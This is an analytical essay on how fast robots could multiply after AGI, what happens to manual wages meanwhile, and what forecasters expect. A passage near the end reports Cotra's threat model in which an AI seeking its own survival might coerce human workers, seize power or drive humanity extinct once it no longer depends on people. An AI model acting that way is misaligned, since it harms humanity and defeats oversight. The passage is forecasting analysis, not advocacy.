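These doubling times assume an economy that already consists mostly of heavy industry. To reach the fastest-growing mix, machinery would have to rise from 1.1% of current American output to 17.1%, and primary metals from 0.6% to 6.7%. The economy has to build up these industries before it can grow at full speed.

In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder models this transition while keeping people's consumption at today's level. Machinery and metals double within months, because they start small and receive most of the investment. Electricity and other utilities are the slowest of the industries that matter most, because they are already large and take a lot of capital to expand. Binder therefore uses them to judge when the economy as a whole has doubled. Even with plants running day and night and no construction delays, utilities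 take 2.4 years to double. With half-year delays and half of all output reinvested, they take 4.3 years, then 2.3 years to double again.

Stripping existing factories for parts or converting them to new uses would save a few months at most, because most capital either produces things people need or is the wrong kind, such as housing.

But robots could become common well before total output doubled. They start from almost nothing, and robot manufacturing takes up only 1.4% of output in Binder's fastest-growing economy. With plants running day and night, the number of robots in his model passes 20 million in about the fourth year and reaches hundreds of millions by the eighth. The first doubling of output takes several years, but that is a poor estimate of how long people would keep their physical advantage, which depends more on the number of robots and where their owners put them to work.

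### Could robots double in months?

In his interview with Patel, Shulman said the robot stock could double in less than a year, and later in months. He began with a $50,000 robot that does a few hundred thousand dollars of work a year, which pays for itself within months. He distinguished this financial payback from physical copying. A company that normally spreads the cost of a factory over ten years would have to recover most of it in one, which he thought could raise capital costs tenfold. He expected mass production, the disappearance of wages and better designs to cut costs by about as much.

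Whether those savings would really cancel out the tenfold increase is the weak point, since Shulman was giving a rough estimate in conversation. Binder's third part gives him some support. It looks for faster ways to use existing or past technology, and estimates doubling times of four to eight months. The savings come from several changes:

- Companies would no longer need offices, payroll departments or vehicles with cabs for drivers.
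- AI could run every plant nearly as well as the best-managed plants run now.
- Manufacturers could make cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, because a machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment when the economy doubles every year.
- Factories could return to older methods that use more labour and less machinery.

A steel mill that employed fifty people in 1947 may have needed less equipment per ton than a modern mill that employs five. The modern mill is cheaper when wages are high, but the old one may be better if robots make labour cheap. Binder finds that the growth rate the American economy could reach with free labour has more than halved since 1947, as companies replaced workers with machines.

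He is confident about the offices but much less confident about management, short-lived equipment and substituting labour for machinery. The figures also depend on AGI eliminating the time companies spend on regulation, and on construction being as fast as the best current examples. Four to eight months is therefore plausible for a mature robot economy that has redesigned its factories. It is a poor estimate for the first few years, when companies would still use factories designed for people.

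Delays also make very short doubling times hard to reach. In the formula above, raising *a* tenfold, from 0.8 to 8, would cut the doubling time from ten months to one if there were no delay. With a half-year delay, the doubling time would still be about three and a half months.

### From a million robots to a third of a billion

The effect of the doubling time is easiest to see in an example. Assume that robots have to match the physical work of a billion people, and that each robot works at human speed for three eight-hour shifts a day. That takes about 333 million robots. If the starting stock is S, the number of doublings needed is

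log₂(333 million / S),

which is 8.4 for a million robots and 5.1 for ten million. The table converts these into years, assuming that the doubling time stays constant.

| Doubling time (assumed) | Starting with 1 million robots | Starting with 10 million robots |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.2 years | 2.5 years |
| 12 months | 8.4 years | 5.1 years |
| 24 months | 16.8 years | 10.1 years |

The number of robots that human workers build at the beginning matters a great deal, because a tenfold larger starting stock needs 3.3 fewer doublings to reach the same size. If the stock doubles every year, starting with ten million robots instead of one million gets it there more than three years sooner.

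The wait depends more on the doubling time than on the number of robots needed. If each robot did only a third as much work, the number needed would rise to a billion, which adds 1.6 doublings. Changing the doubling time changes the whole wait in proportion.

Most of the robots would also be built near the end. If a million robots doubled every year, there would be only 32 million after five years, less than a tenth of the number needed. People would still be doing most of the manual work at that point, and robots would take over most of it in the next three and a half years.

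Binder's model gives a similar timescale. If 20 million robots in year 4 doubled every year, there would be 320 million in year 8. But his model covers only the United States, and this version leaves out construction delays, so the agreement with a worldwide example is partly luck.

### Tasks that people still have to do

If robots can't do some of the work in the network, Binder argues, people freed from other jobs could do it. He says that if people still have to handle one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold, or 4.3 doublings, before it needs more workers. He thinks engineers would probably have automated the remaining tasks by then.

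His arithmetic assumes that everyone can move into the remaining jobs. If only a quarter of the workforce could do them, because they required years of training or were too far away, production could grow only fivefold, or 2.3 doublings. The limit also depends on the share of tasks that resist automation. If one task in five did, production could grow only fivefold even if everyone could move into the remaining jobs.

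The economists Jones and Tonetti are much more pessimistic about growth. In their model, automation speeds up the economy very slowly because of "weak links", tasks that limit output no matter how much of everything else gets done. Even when machines do most tasks, the ones left to people hold back output. For example, a factory with unlimited gears still can't ship a robot if no one connects the last cable.

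Jones and Tonetti disagree with Binder partly because they model the output of the whole economy and the production of new ideas, while he asks only whether industry can make more industry. A shortage of nurses could hold down living standards without stopping a steelworks from expanding. But the two views also conflict directly, because a few hard-to-automate tasks in mining, chipmaking or construction would eventually stop Binder's economy from doubling every year. His answer then depends on automating those tasks within about the first four doublings.

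### Materials and chips

Metals are unlikely to stop the first few doublings. Copper is probably the most restrictive of the bulk industrial metals. Most of the copper ever mined is still in use, so doubling the stock of buildings and machines would require about as much again. Miners would have to dig poorer ore, and Binder estimates that each ton would take 1.4 times as much mining capital if the economy doubled and 3.3 times as much if it grew tenfold. Aluminium could replace copper in many cables and motors. He calculates that poorer ores would reduce overall growth by only about 0.02 a year. These estimates come from appendices that he wrote with heavy AI assistance and describes as less polished than his main text.

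Chips are a more serious worry. In the comments on the first part, a reader argued that advanced chip production could become the main bottleneck because it is complex and slow to expand. Binder replied that chips are a small share of the capital his economy needs, so it could build far more chip factories. But he conceded that he hadn't studied the problem in detail, and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside one of his larger industries.

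The same weakness could affect other parts. His tables treat each industry's output as a single product measured in dollars, so they can't show a shortage of precision reducers if the rest of the machinery industry has spare capacity. Robots and AI could build more gear-cutting machines, but he doesn't model how quickly they could do it. This matters most in the first few years, because after several doublings even small, specialised suppliers would have had time to expand.

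### Energy

Oil is the resource most likely to run short. About half of all recoverable oil is already gone, and Binder estimates that building four times today's stock of capital would largely exhaust the rest. Coal and gas would last longer, but burning them on that scale would do enormous damage to the climate.

Running the economy on electricity would slow its growth. Before allowing for delays or consumption, Binder's doubling time rises from 11 months to about 17 with nuclear power and 18 with solar panels and four-hour batteries, at the costs he expects in 2030. Another reader objected that reliable solar power needs far more than four hours of storage. Binder agreed, so the solar figure is probably too optimistic for current technology.

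Relying on solar power would also limit growth, as a reader of Forethought's research note pointed out, because a solar-powered factory has to collect enough energy to make the panels for its copy. The fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day. The panel needs ten days to produce the energy used to make it, so an economy powered by such panels could double no faster than about once a week, even if nothing else limited its growth. Real panels need roughly a year, which would put the limit at about eight months. Doubling faster than that would require fossil fuels, nuclear power or panels that take much less energy to make.

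### Would anyone let it happen?

Regulation could slow the growth in robots more than any shortage of materials. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, include it among nine arguments against a roughly tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Its effect depends on whether governments delay factories or forbid them. In the formula for construction delays, an average five-year delay raises the doubling time from ten months to 2.9 years. If permits took that long, people would stay ahead in many jobs for much longer, but robots would still multiply.

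Binder doubts that bans would last. He argues that if one American state refused automated factories, investors would build them in the next, and that if a country held back, its rivals would become richer and better armed. In a simple model in the second part of his series, the economy doubles in about five years if investors put 13% of American output into an automated sector, and in about twelve if they put in just 0.1%. Growth could therefore still come, some years later, if only a few places allowed automated industry. That is a good argument against expecting a permanent halt, but seven more years would greatly extend the period in which people keep the advantage in physical work.

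Others doubt there would be enough demand. One commenter on the first part asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that governments and companies might keep expanding to compete with each other, including in arms races. Ordinary demand would probably be enough for the first few doublings, since Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standards of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. People would also want to consume some of the output as the economy grew. Binder calculates that if they reinvested half of it, the economy would double every 20 months.

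In a post sharing the interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, Grilo (2026) argues more broadly that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". The criticism is fair because Binder calculates the fastest growth that current production methods allow, and his transition model assumes a planner who directs every industry's investment towards growth. Real investors would misjudge which parts were about to run short, and some would wait to see whether the robots worked.

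Binder acknowledges that his results depend on full automation, and says that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that it won't happen.

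## What would people's physical work be worth in the meantime?

While robots were scarce, AGI would probably make people's physical work more valuable, because planning and design would be cheap and there would be too few machines to carry out the plans. People would also be building the robots that later competed with them. Their earnings until then would depend on how much AI raised their output, how many office workers moved into physical work, and how long robots stayed scarce.

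### AI-directed human labour

Shulman told Patel that even in an advanced factory, workers spend much of their time looking at things and deciding what to change, and only a limited part moving their hands. If an AI did the looking and deciding through a phone and headset, someone with no training could do skilled work. Shulman expects the AI to coach better than any person and to help people with the movements using augmented reality (images laid over what the wearer sees). He compares people to existing computer chips that could run new software, since AI could start directing billions of underused hands without a factory having to make them.

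He thinks that bringing everyone closer to rich-country productivity could raise output five- or tenfold, because the average income worldwide is around $10,000 a year, while skilled workers in rich countries can earn over $100,000. He acknowledges that this estimate ignores the time needed to build tools for everyone. He also guesses that hand movements make up about 10% of the work people do now, so a rich country that moved its office workers into physical jobs could have about ten times as many hands at work.

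Davidson and Hadshar's note for Forethought describes the same phase in more detail. Manual workers would wear cameras and microphones, and AI would use the recordings to advise each worker in real time. AI would also improve processes across whole factories and adjust the plans for complicated projects as work went on. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that physical output could rise about tenfold.

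| Source of the increase | Factor | Basis for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| More productive workers | 2 | The best workers in a company produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average |
| Better-run organisations | 3 | The top companies are about 3 times as productive as the average |
| More manual workers | 2 | A guess at the effect of office workers switching to manual jobs |

The factors multiply to 12, which Davidson and Hadshar round to 10. They say they are uncertain about every factor, and each looks more like an upper limit than a central estimate.

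The factor for better workers assumes that instruction can close the gap between average and excellent. Some of that gap is knowledge, which an AI could supply, but some of it is strength, speed and practice. *From Automation to Augmentation* (2026) cites a study in which generative AI raised productivity in customer support by 14% on average and by 34% for novices. AGI would give much better advice than that AI did, but a support agent can send a suggested answer immediately, while a new bricklayer would have to carry out the advice without years of practice.

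The larger gain for novices suggests that guidance would help people most when they were changing jobs. But former office workers would start out below the average manual worker, so part of the gain would only bring them up to today's average.

*From Automation to Augmentation* also argues that the benefit depends on how a workplace uses AI, including whether workers can overrule it. Being able to overrule it could matter a lot in manual work, because someone tightening a bolt can feel a crossed thread that a camera can't see.

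The factor for better-run organisations is the largest and probably the least reliable. Top companies may have newer machines, better locations or products that sell for more, and an AI manager can't copy those quickly. Top companies probably also employ better workers, so multiplying 3 by 2 probably counts some of the same advantage twice.

The factor for more manual workers is plausible in the United States, but it is close to the maximum. If physical tasks take up 46% of working hours there, as Anthropic estimates, moving everyone into full-time physical work would multiply the hours of physical work by about 2.2. Shulman's tenfold increase is possible only if AI also takes over nearly all the looking and deciding within manual jobs, and people then keep their hands moving all day, which few could do for long. In poorer countries, where more people already do manual work, even a doubling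 may be impossible.

The new workers would also need equipment. In a standard production formula where labour and equipment each account for half of costs, doubling the labour with the same equipment raises output by only 41%. The equipment shortage might be less severe at first because many factories could add a night shift, though a building site with one crane would have more trouble.

If each factor brought half the gain that Davidson and Hadshar suggest, output would be 1.5 × 2 × 1.5, or 4.5, times as high. Even then, companies could use much of the extra output to make gears, factories and robots, so the better AI-directed labour worked, the sooner robots would replace it.

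### Has anyone tested AI guidance on manual workers?

There is little direct evidence that AI guidance makes manual workers more productive. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) discusses randomised trials of generative AI, but its examples of the people tested are consultants, web developers and customer service agents, who all work mainly at screens.

Research on smart glasses is closer to what Shulman has in mind, but most of it is at an early stage. *Pro²Assist* (2026) presents an assistant that watches through the wearer's glasses and offers help during long procedures without being asked. *IndEgo* (2025) provides recordings of industrial work for developing such assistants, and notes that earlier recordings of similar tasks mostly show people at a desk or workstation. *Egocentric Co-Pilot* (2026) was evaluated by people who rated recordings of an assistant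 answering questions about the weather, making simple plans and advising on board games. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026) describes user studies that include one in which 18 people rated how valuable they found the information they received, and one in which 12 people composed notes while walking.

Some tradespeople already use AI without glasses. PYMNTS's *Blue-Collar Workers Turn to AI, One Photo at a Time* describes industrial mechanics and car technicians who photograph a faulty part, such as an overheating bearing, and get a probable cause. This suggests that AI can already help with the diagnostic part of a manual job, but it doesn't show how much time AI saves. A trial that gave half a class of apprentice electricians an AI coach would be fairly cheap and provide better evidence than comparing average workers with excellent ones.

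### Why manual wages could rise

Even if AI didn't make manual workers any more skilled, it could still raise their pay by making the work that complements theirs abundant. Let C be the amount of cognitive work in an economy and H the amount of physical work, and suppose that output is

Y = CH/(C + H).

In this formula, neither kind of work can fully replace the other. If H is 1, output stays below 1 however large C becomes, much as a thousand architects can't put up a house without builders. In a competitive market, the wage for physical work equals the extra output from one more unit of it, which is

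C²/(C + H)².

If C and H both equal 1 before AGI, the wage is 1/4. The table shows later wages and output relative to their pre-AGI levels.

| Situation | C | H | Manual wage | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AI raises cognitive work tenfold | 10 | 1 | 3.3 | 1.8 |
| Office workers also move into manual jobs | 10 | 2 | 2.8 | 3.3 |
| Robots add 9 units to the original manual workforce | 10 | 10 | 1 | 10 |

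When AI raises cognitive work to 10 units, the manual wage rises to 100/121, or 3.3 times its old level. Pay for a unit of cognitive work falls by 97%, which gives office workers a strong reason to switch to physical work. If they double the supply of physical work, the wage settles at 2.8 times its old level. Physical workers, including the office workers who were able to switch, then earn more than they did before AGI. But once robots add nine units of physical work to the original one, the wage returns to its old level, even though the economy produces ten times as much.

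The manual wage would fall slowly at first. Suppose robots could do 1% as much physical work as people when AGI arrived, and the number of robots doubled every year while C stayed at 10 and no office workers switched. After six years, the wage would still be nearly three times its original level, but after ten years it would be about 11% below that level.

These results depend most on how easily cognitive work can replace physical work. If the two were perfect substitutes, so that Y = C + H, extra cognitive work wouldn't raise the manual wage. With another common formula, Y = √(CH), a tenfold increase in C multiplies the wage by 3.2, almost the same as in the table. But under that formula the wage can rise without limit, while the original formula caps it at four times its starting level. AGI might also redesign products so that they need less physical work, and manual workers would then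 gain less.

With both CH/(C + H) and √(CH), the wage depends on the ratio of C to H, not on the number of robots alone. If cognitive work had grown to 100 units by the time robots added their nine units of physical work, the wage under the original formula would still be 3.3 times its old level.

The example also treats all physical work as the same. Real robots will be good at some tasks long before others, so a million robots that could carry materials but not connect cables might lower the pay of porters and raise the pay of electricians. The example leaves out land, tools and raw materials too. If those were scarcer than physical labor, their owners would take much of the gain.

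### The cost of replacing a worker

*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what happens to wages in the long run. It assumes that AGI can do every kind of work given enough computing, and that the supply of computing grows without limit. For physical work, "computing" means a bundle of inputs that includes the machines' energy. Under these assumptions, wages converge to the value of the computing needed to replace the worker.

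Suppose the computing and energy a machine needs to plaster a wall could instead produce $20 of other goods. A builder who hires a plasterer frees those resources, so the plasterer's work is worth $20. If the plasterer asks for more, the builder uses the machine.

Restrepo distinguishes between bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and accessory work, which doesn't. Producing energy and maintaining infrastructure are probably bottlenecks, while crafts and fine dining may be accessory. Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, although people can still work alongside them. Some accessory work may stay entirely human, because the computing power it would need is more useful elsewhere. In both cases wages eventually grow more slowly than the economy, and labour's share of income approaches zero.

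A shrinking share of income doesn't have to mean lower pay. Restrepo argues that total wages would end up higher than before AGI, because people could otherwise set up a zone without AGI and keep producing as they do now. A competitive economy would have to pay them at least as much as they could earn there. He acknowledges that this argument fails if people and machines need the same limited resources. This exception is serious for physical work, because plumbers and robots both use copper, and robot owners might outbid a zone without AGI for land and electricity.

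His account of the transition fits well with a period when people keep the advantage in physical work. If the technology is ready but computing is scarce, machines take over tasks one by one, and wages adjust gradually. If computing is plentiful but nobody has worked out how to automate a task, the people who do it can earn far more than the long-run wage, until someone solves the problem and their pay drops suddenly. A long lag in robots' capabilities would resemble the second case. But because robots take years to build, manual wages would probably fall more gradually than the wages of workers such as translators, whose replacement needs only software and chips.

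### Could physical work stay human?

In *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, Bara (2025) adds the difficulty of physical skill to Restrepo's model. Bara assumes that physical tasks need much more computing than cognitive ones, and that for some essential physical tasks no amount would be enough. People then keep doing those tasks, and labour keeps a fixed share of income instead of shrinking to nothing. If the economy depends equally on cognitive and physical work, as in the formula √(CH), that share is half.

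The permanent version of this result follows almost directly from assuming that machines can never do some essential tasks. Human bodies do all of these tasks on about 100 watts, so no obvious physical law prevents machines from doing them. Bara grants that if machines can do the tasks but need a very large amount of computing, they eventually take over, and gives an example in which this takes 92 years.

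The 92-year figure is not a usable forecast. Bara puts the world's AI computing capacity at 10²² FLOPS, which normally means calculations per second, but the example treats it as 10²² calculations per year. With about 31.5 million seconds in a year, the capacity would be about 3 × 10²⁹ calculations a year. The physical work in the example needs 10³⁰, which computing capacity would reach in about 6 years at Bara's growth rate of about 22% a year.

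The example also covers the work of only 500,000 people. For a billion full-time workers, the corrected figure would be about 44 years. It would be lower if computing grew faster than 22% a year, and the totals Restrepo cites imply growth of nearly 50% a year since 2007.

The computing power assumed necessary to control a robot matters even more. Bara says tasks such as skilled handling need between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ calculations a second, partly for detailed physics simulation. Today's robot models appear to use much less. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 has nearly 5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). As a rule of thumb, a model does two calculations per parameter for each token it processes. If π0.7 processed 1,000 tokens of images and text ten times a second, it would need about 10¹⁴ calculations a second, a tenth of Bara's minimum and a ten-thousandth of his maximum.

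This estimate is rough and leaves out the separate models that plan the steps and draw pictures of the goal. More importantly, π0.7 is far less capable than a person, so a robot that could do an electrician's whole job might need a much larger model. But detailed physics simulation is used mainly in training, which developers can do once and then copy the result to every robot.

Converted to dollars, Bara's range is wide enough to support almost any conclusion. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that an Nvidia H100 chip costs around $30,000 and has computing power close to that of a human brain. The chip does very roughly 10¹⁵ calculations a second. If it ran nonstop for three years, it would cost a little over $1 an hour, not counting electricity. Computing would therefore cost about $1 an hour at the bottom of Bara's range and more than $1,000 an hour at the top. At the value in the example, it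 would cost about $300 an hour, which would make people cheaper than robots for most jobs. At π0.7's level, it would cost about 11 cents an hour.

If anything keeps physical work human, it will therefore probably be robot hands that wear out, touch sensors that don't work well enough, or a shortage of robots, rather than limits on computing. Any of these could make Bara's conclusion hold for a time, because people would keep a large share of income as long as essential physical work depended on them.

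### Pay in the trades in 2025 and 2026

The AI data centre boom shows on a small scale what happens when a rich industry urgently needs manual workers. In a 2026 survey by two American construction industry bodies, reported in Scripps News' *AI data center boom fueling a construction worker crunch*, 58% of firms said data centres had increased competition for workers, and nearly half felt pressure to raise wages.

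Data-centre work pays about 32% more than other construction, according to Skillit, a recruitment platform for the building trades. Its chief executive gives the example of a wage rising from $30 an hour to $40. The job site Indeed found a 42% premium for hourly installation and maintenance jobs at data centres, according to PYMNTS's *Data Center Gold Rush Sparks Big Paydays for Electricians* (2026), which summarises a New York Times report.

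These premiums compare pay at data centres with pay at other workplaces, so they don't show that pay has risen by a third across the trades. Part of the difference is probably compensation for working in remote places. The boom has also partly offset a slowdown in office and housing construction, so some electricians may be earning more while others have less work. Contractors also blame the shortage on immigration enforcement, which has nothing to do with AI.

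The boom is also only a partial test of the wage formula. Demand for electricians has risen because companies want data centers, not because cheap AI planning has made each electrician's work more valuable. The boom does show that the supply of skilled workers responds slowly to higher pay.

Most of the movement so far seems to be among people who already have a trade. PYMNTS describes contractors luring workers from one project to another with bonuses and larger daily allowances. There is much less evidence of office workers retraining. The head of Google's data-centre work says hundreds of thousands of skilled trade jobs are open in the United States (Fore, 2026, *Google data center lead says ‘hundreds of thousands’ of skilled trade jobs*). Google wants more tradespeople, so it has an interest in making the opportunity sound large, but if many office workers were already moving into the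 trades, employers would presumably complain less about shortages. An AI coach might speed up the move by shortening the training, but it wouldn't change licensing rules or make an accountant in a city willing to live near a rural building site.

### Who gains, and what is left afterwards

Manual workers would probably gain as a group while robots were scarce, but the most skilled might not gain the most. An electrician earns more than a labourer largely because of what they know, and that knowledge would be less valuable if an AI could tell anyone what to do. Strength, a steady hand and a willingness to travel would still be scarce. Shulman expects particularly large gains for people in poor countries, where labour is plentiful and expertise is scarce, though they would need tools and a reliable connection as well as advice.

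People who couldn't do physical work because of age, disability or caring responsibilities would be much worse off. In the wage example, pay for cognitive work falls by 97%, so those who depended on it would need savings or support from others. Once office workers in the example have moved into manual work, manual workers receive 83% of all income and the owners of AI receive 17%, so taxes to support everyone else would have to come largely from manual wages.

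Later, when machines did most of the physical work too, the machines' owners would receive most of the income, and governments could tax that income instead of wages. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that redistribution could then far exceed even very high wages. In his example, someone who could earn $500,000 a year by working receives $100 million as a share of the revenue from land and natural resources. He thinks voters in democracies would insist on something like this. He is much less confident about dictatorships, which would no longer need their citizens as workers, soldiers or taxpayers.

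Comparative advantage could still leave people with work after robots had surpassed them at everything, but they could charge no more than a robot would cost for the same job. It also wouldn't guarantee that any essential tasks were left to people alone. With AGI, machines would be like a very large country trading with a small one. Restrepo points out that in such a case the large country can go on producing everything and set the prices, while the small one specialises.

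People might keep some jobs because customers prefer a human. Restrepo thinks care, hospitality and therapy could stay human for a long time because imitating human warmth may take a huge amount of computing, but he expects the pay to be limited. Shulman doubts that the preference would last. In his example, a robot nanny is available day and night, never loses patience and has learned from millions of other children. If incomes were fairly equal, parents would also have to work about an hour to pay for each hour of a human nanny's time, so he thinks most would choose the robot.

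The high manual wages before that point would also be hard to plan around. Restrepo observes that the highest earners would be people whose work happened to be the last anyone learned to automate. Someone who trained for two years to enter a trade might have ten good years in it, or robots might be able to do the job before the training ended.

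## What do forecasters expect about the order and the length of the gap?

Most forecasters who have considered both expect AI to take over desk work before robots take over manual work. Hardly any have estimated the time between the two, so their views on the gap mostly have to be inferred from forecasts of related events. They disagree most about when AI could do without people altogether.

### Self-sufficient AI

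Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, uses the term self-sufficient AI for AI and machinery that could maintain and expand themselves with no human input. If a plague killed everyone, such an AI could keep its power stations running, repair its robots, and mine quartz to make silicon chips that run more copies of itself. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the technology journalist Timothy Lee disagree about when this will be possible. Cotra thinks it is more likely than not within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years, with a median of 50 years and a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens.

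Both dates are forecasts of self-sufficient AI, not of the robotics revolution. Self-sufficient AI would not need robot cooks, nurses or hairdressers, because it would have nobody to serve, but it would need machines for every job in the AI supply chain. Robots might do 99% of manual work decades before they could do the last 1%, so Lee could be right about self-sufficiency even if the robotics revolution came much sooner.

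Cotra distinguishes three stages of automation on her blog, Planned Obsolescence. At "adequacy", machines could keep an industry going by themselves, however badly. Farming hasn't reached this stage, because tractors make farmers far more productive but would produce nothing if all the farmers left. At "parity", an industry would lose more by giving up its AI than by giving up its people. At "supremacy", people would only get in the way, as a human partner does for a strong chess program.

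To be barely self-sufficient, AI only has to do the jobs in the AI supply chain adequately. People could still be better than robots at many of them, so they could keep their physical advantage for some time after AI stopped needing them.

### Brains, bodies and repairs

Cotra thinks humanoids are of little use today mainly because their control software is poor. If better software could make existing robots useful, AI could operate tens of thousands of them straight away, and the remaining task would be to build more.

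Lee thinks robot bodies are inadequate too. Like Brooks, he doubts that robot hands can match human ones, but he considers durability at least as important. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for 10 to 30 years. A robot that had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor would not be worth buying. Skin and muscle also repair themselves, and Lee thinks machines made of steel and plastic may never match them at some tasks, much as aeroplanes still can't land on a branch.

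The teleoperation experiments support Cotra on control, but they were too brief to answer Lee's point about repairs.

Even with a working prototype, Lee expects that putting 100 million or a billion affordable, easily repaired robots to work would take 10 to 20 years. Cotra asked him whether future output could be extrapolated if everyone agreed that the robots were good enough and production was doubling every year from 1,000. He accepted that costs and output become fairly predictable once mass production has begun. He thought it much harder to predict when robots would become reliable enough, and compared this to the years Waymo needed to go from handling 99% of situations to nearly all of them.

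Lee's range of 10 to 20 years roughly matches annual doubling, which would take output from 1,000 to 100 million a year in about 17 years. But the industry already makes more than 1,000 humanoids a year and is expected to make about 50,000 in 2026. Growing from there to 100 million a year would take 11 years if output doubled annually, or about six at the current pace. Lee's range therefore looks slow for production alone, unless today's humanoids are so far from adequate that their production figures are barely relevant.

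### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Lee also doubts that AI would have all the knowledge it needed. He imagines everyone in the semiconductor industry disappearing and leaving behind the machines and textbooks. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know things about particular machines that aren't written in any manual.

Cotra replies that companies will want to automate valuable jobs in chip factories, so they will train AI on what the workers know while the workers are still there. She adds that AI may also become good enough at learning that it can read the textbooks, do a job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

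Lee questioned whether automating factory work would be very profitable, since it would save wages but might not speed up production much. Clara Collier, who interviewed Lee and Cotra, suggested that a shortage of trained people limits the building of new factories. Cotra agreed that there would be strong pressure to expand, because AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can supply.

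Cotra's reply is convincing for chip factories but less so for the obscure companies that supply them, where automating a few workers may earn very little. She expects general-purpose robots to do that work. Language models learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at around the same time because developers trained them on a broad mixture of text, and she thinks robots will learn physical skills in the same way. The main evidence against this so far is that robots are bad at transferring skills to new places.

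Cotra and Lee agree that AGI would arrive before capable robots. Lee thinks an AI could in theory run a whole society by giving instructions to people with cameras and earpieces, and that this would be possible "a decade or longer" before robots could do everything people do at a reasonable cost. Neither gives a more direct estimate of how long people would keep the advantage in physical work. Lee's estimate is for robots that can do every task, so robots could take over most manual work earlier.

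### How many people would AI still need?

Cotra guesses that today's AI depends on the work of tens of millions of people. She would like someone to map the whole supply chain, count the people it needs and track how that count falls. She thinks the number could plausibly drop to thousands, with millions of robots doing nearly everything and people handling a few leftover jobs, as in the most automated factories.

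Lee expects companies to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs with specialised machines and hire people for the rest. When Cotra proposed a society with only a thousand human workers, Lee thought tens of millions more likely because the remaining work is so scattered. He thinks people would still have to climb telephone poles, crawl under buildings to connect cables, and be on hand at a particular mine in Chile when a machine gets stuck.

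Cotra is interested in the number because it bears on whether AI could drive humanity extinct. An AI that wanted to survive couldn't kill everyone while it still depended on people. Self-sufficiency would remove that obstacle, but it would weaken earlier, once the AI needed only a few hundred or a few thousand workers, because it might be able to coerce them or find volunteers.

People's advantage in physical work would give them only limited protection, even while AI needed millions of them. It wouldn't stop an AI from seizing power and keeping people as workers, or protect them from an AI that didn't care about its own survival. The combined forecast of 168 people on the forecasting platform Metaculus is a 1% chance that humans will be extinct five years after AGI. This is weak evidence because nobody would be left to reward a correct forecast of extinction.

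AI might also stop needing people before robots can do physical jobs such as climbing telephone poles. Cotra suggests that superintelligent systems could direct people and robots in laboratories to develop small, partly biological machines that copy themselves, perhaps at a microscopic or molecular scale. People could then still be better than any robot at plumbing but lose whatever protection that gave them. Living cells show that small machines can copy themselves, but not how long it would take to design useful ones. Lee suspects that the necessary technology could take decades to develop, while Cotra doesn't think anyone can be confident that a faster route is very unlikely.

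### Metaculus's two AGI questions

Metaculus combines its users' predictions, and two of its questions about AGI have each attracted about 1,800 or 1,900 users. In late October 2026, the median predicted date was 3 September 2027 for a "weakly general" AI system and 8 November 2030 for a "general" one. Neither question's criteria match the definition of AGI as AI that can do essentially all remote work.

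The weaker question is about four tests on a computer. In the early wording, given in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, a system has to:

- hold a conversation well enough to win a particular prize for chatbots;
- score at least 90% on a test of what ambiguous words refer to;
- do as well on the mathematics part of an American university entrance exam as a student at the 75th percentile;
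- learn to explore every room in an old Atari game within 100 hours of play.

A system could pass all four tests and still be unable to do most office jobs. The date that counts is when someone first publicly describes the successful system, even if the judges decide later. That may be why a quarter of the forecast's probability falls before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed.

The harder question includes a physical task. According to Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question*, the system must assemble a detailed model car, or something equivalent, from written instructions when given suitable actuators. It must also pass a two-hour conversation test with expert questioners and score at least 90% on exam questions from many subjects. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on a prediction market, adds that the system must solve 90%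 of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

By this definition, general AI can't arrive before a robot that can build a model car. Anyone who used November 2030 as the date of AGI would therefore leave out part of the capability lag. The robotic requirement is also fairly weak, because a single demonstration is enough and the robot doesn't have to be cheap or work in an unfamiliar house.

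The medians are also unstable. On 20 June 2026, the Metaculus median was 23 June 2028 for weakly general AI and February 2033 for general AI. Over the next four months, the first date moved more than nine months earlier and the second more than two years earlier. Between March and June, the median for general AI had moved later, from September 2032 to February 2033.

### Robots that build furniture and change nappies

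Yann Rivière, who co-wrote Epoch AI's two studies of robots, has written a series of robotics questions for Metaculus under the username exmateriae. Metaculus' *Questions by exmateriae* shows that users expect robots on sale to be able to assemble IKEA furniture by late 2029 and a personal computer a few months later. In Metaculus' *When will there be a robot available for sale* (2024), the median forecast for a robot that can safely change a baby's nappy was July 2041.

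| Event | Median date | Date of forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | September 2027 | Late October 2026 | About 1,800 |
| Robots on sale can build IKEA furniture | November 2029 | Mid-October 2026 | 32 |
| Robots on sale can build a personal computer | February 2030 | Mid-October 2026 | 23 |
| General AI, including assembly of a model car | November 2030 | Late October 2026 | About 1,900 |
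| General-purpose robots can build a small house | August 2032 | Mid-October 2026 | 16 |
| Reliable, general household robot | August 2032 | November 2025 | 53 |
| Robot on sale can change a nappy | July 2041 | November 2025 | 18 |

These dates imply rapid progress. Rivière and Denain found in February 2026 that robots could do only fragments of furniture assembly, such as positioning planks. Their task requires a robot to build something like a dressing table, without having trained on that piece of furniture, in no more than four times the time an average person takes. For a robot on sale by November 2029 to do this, robots would have to progress from positioning planks to assembling the whole piece in less than four years.

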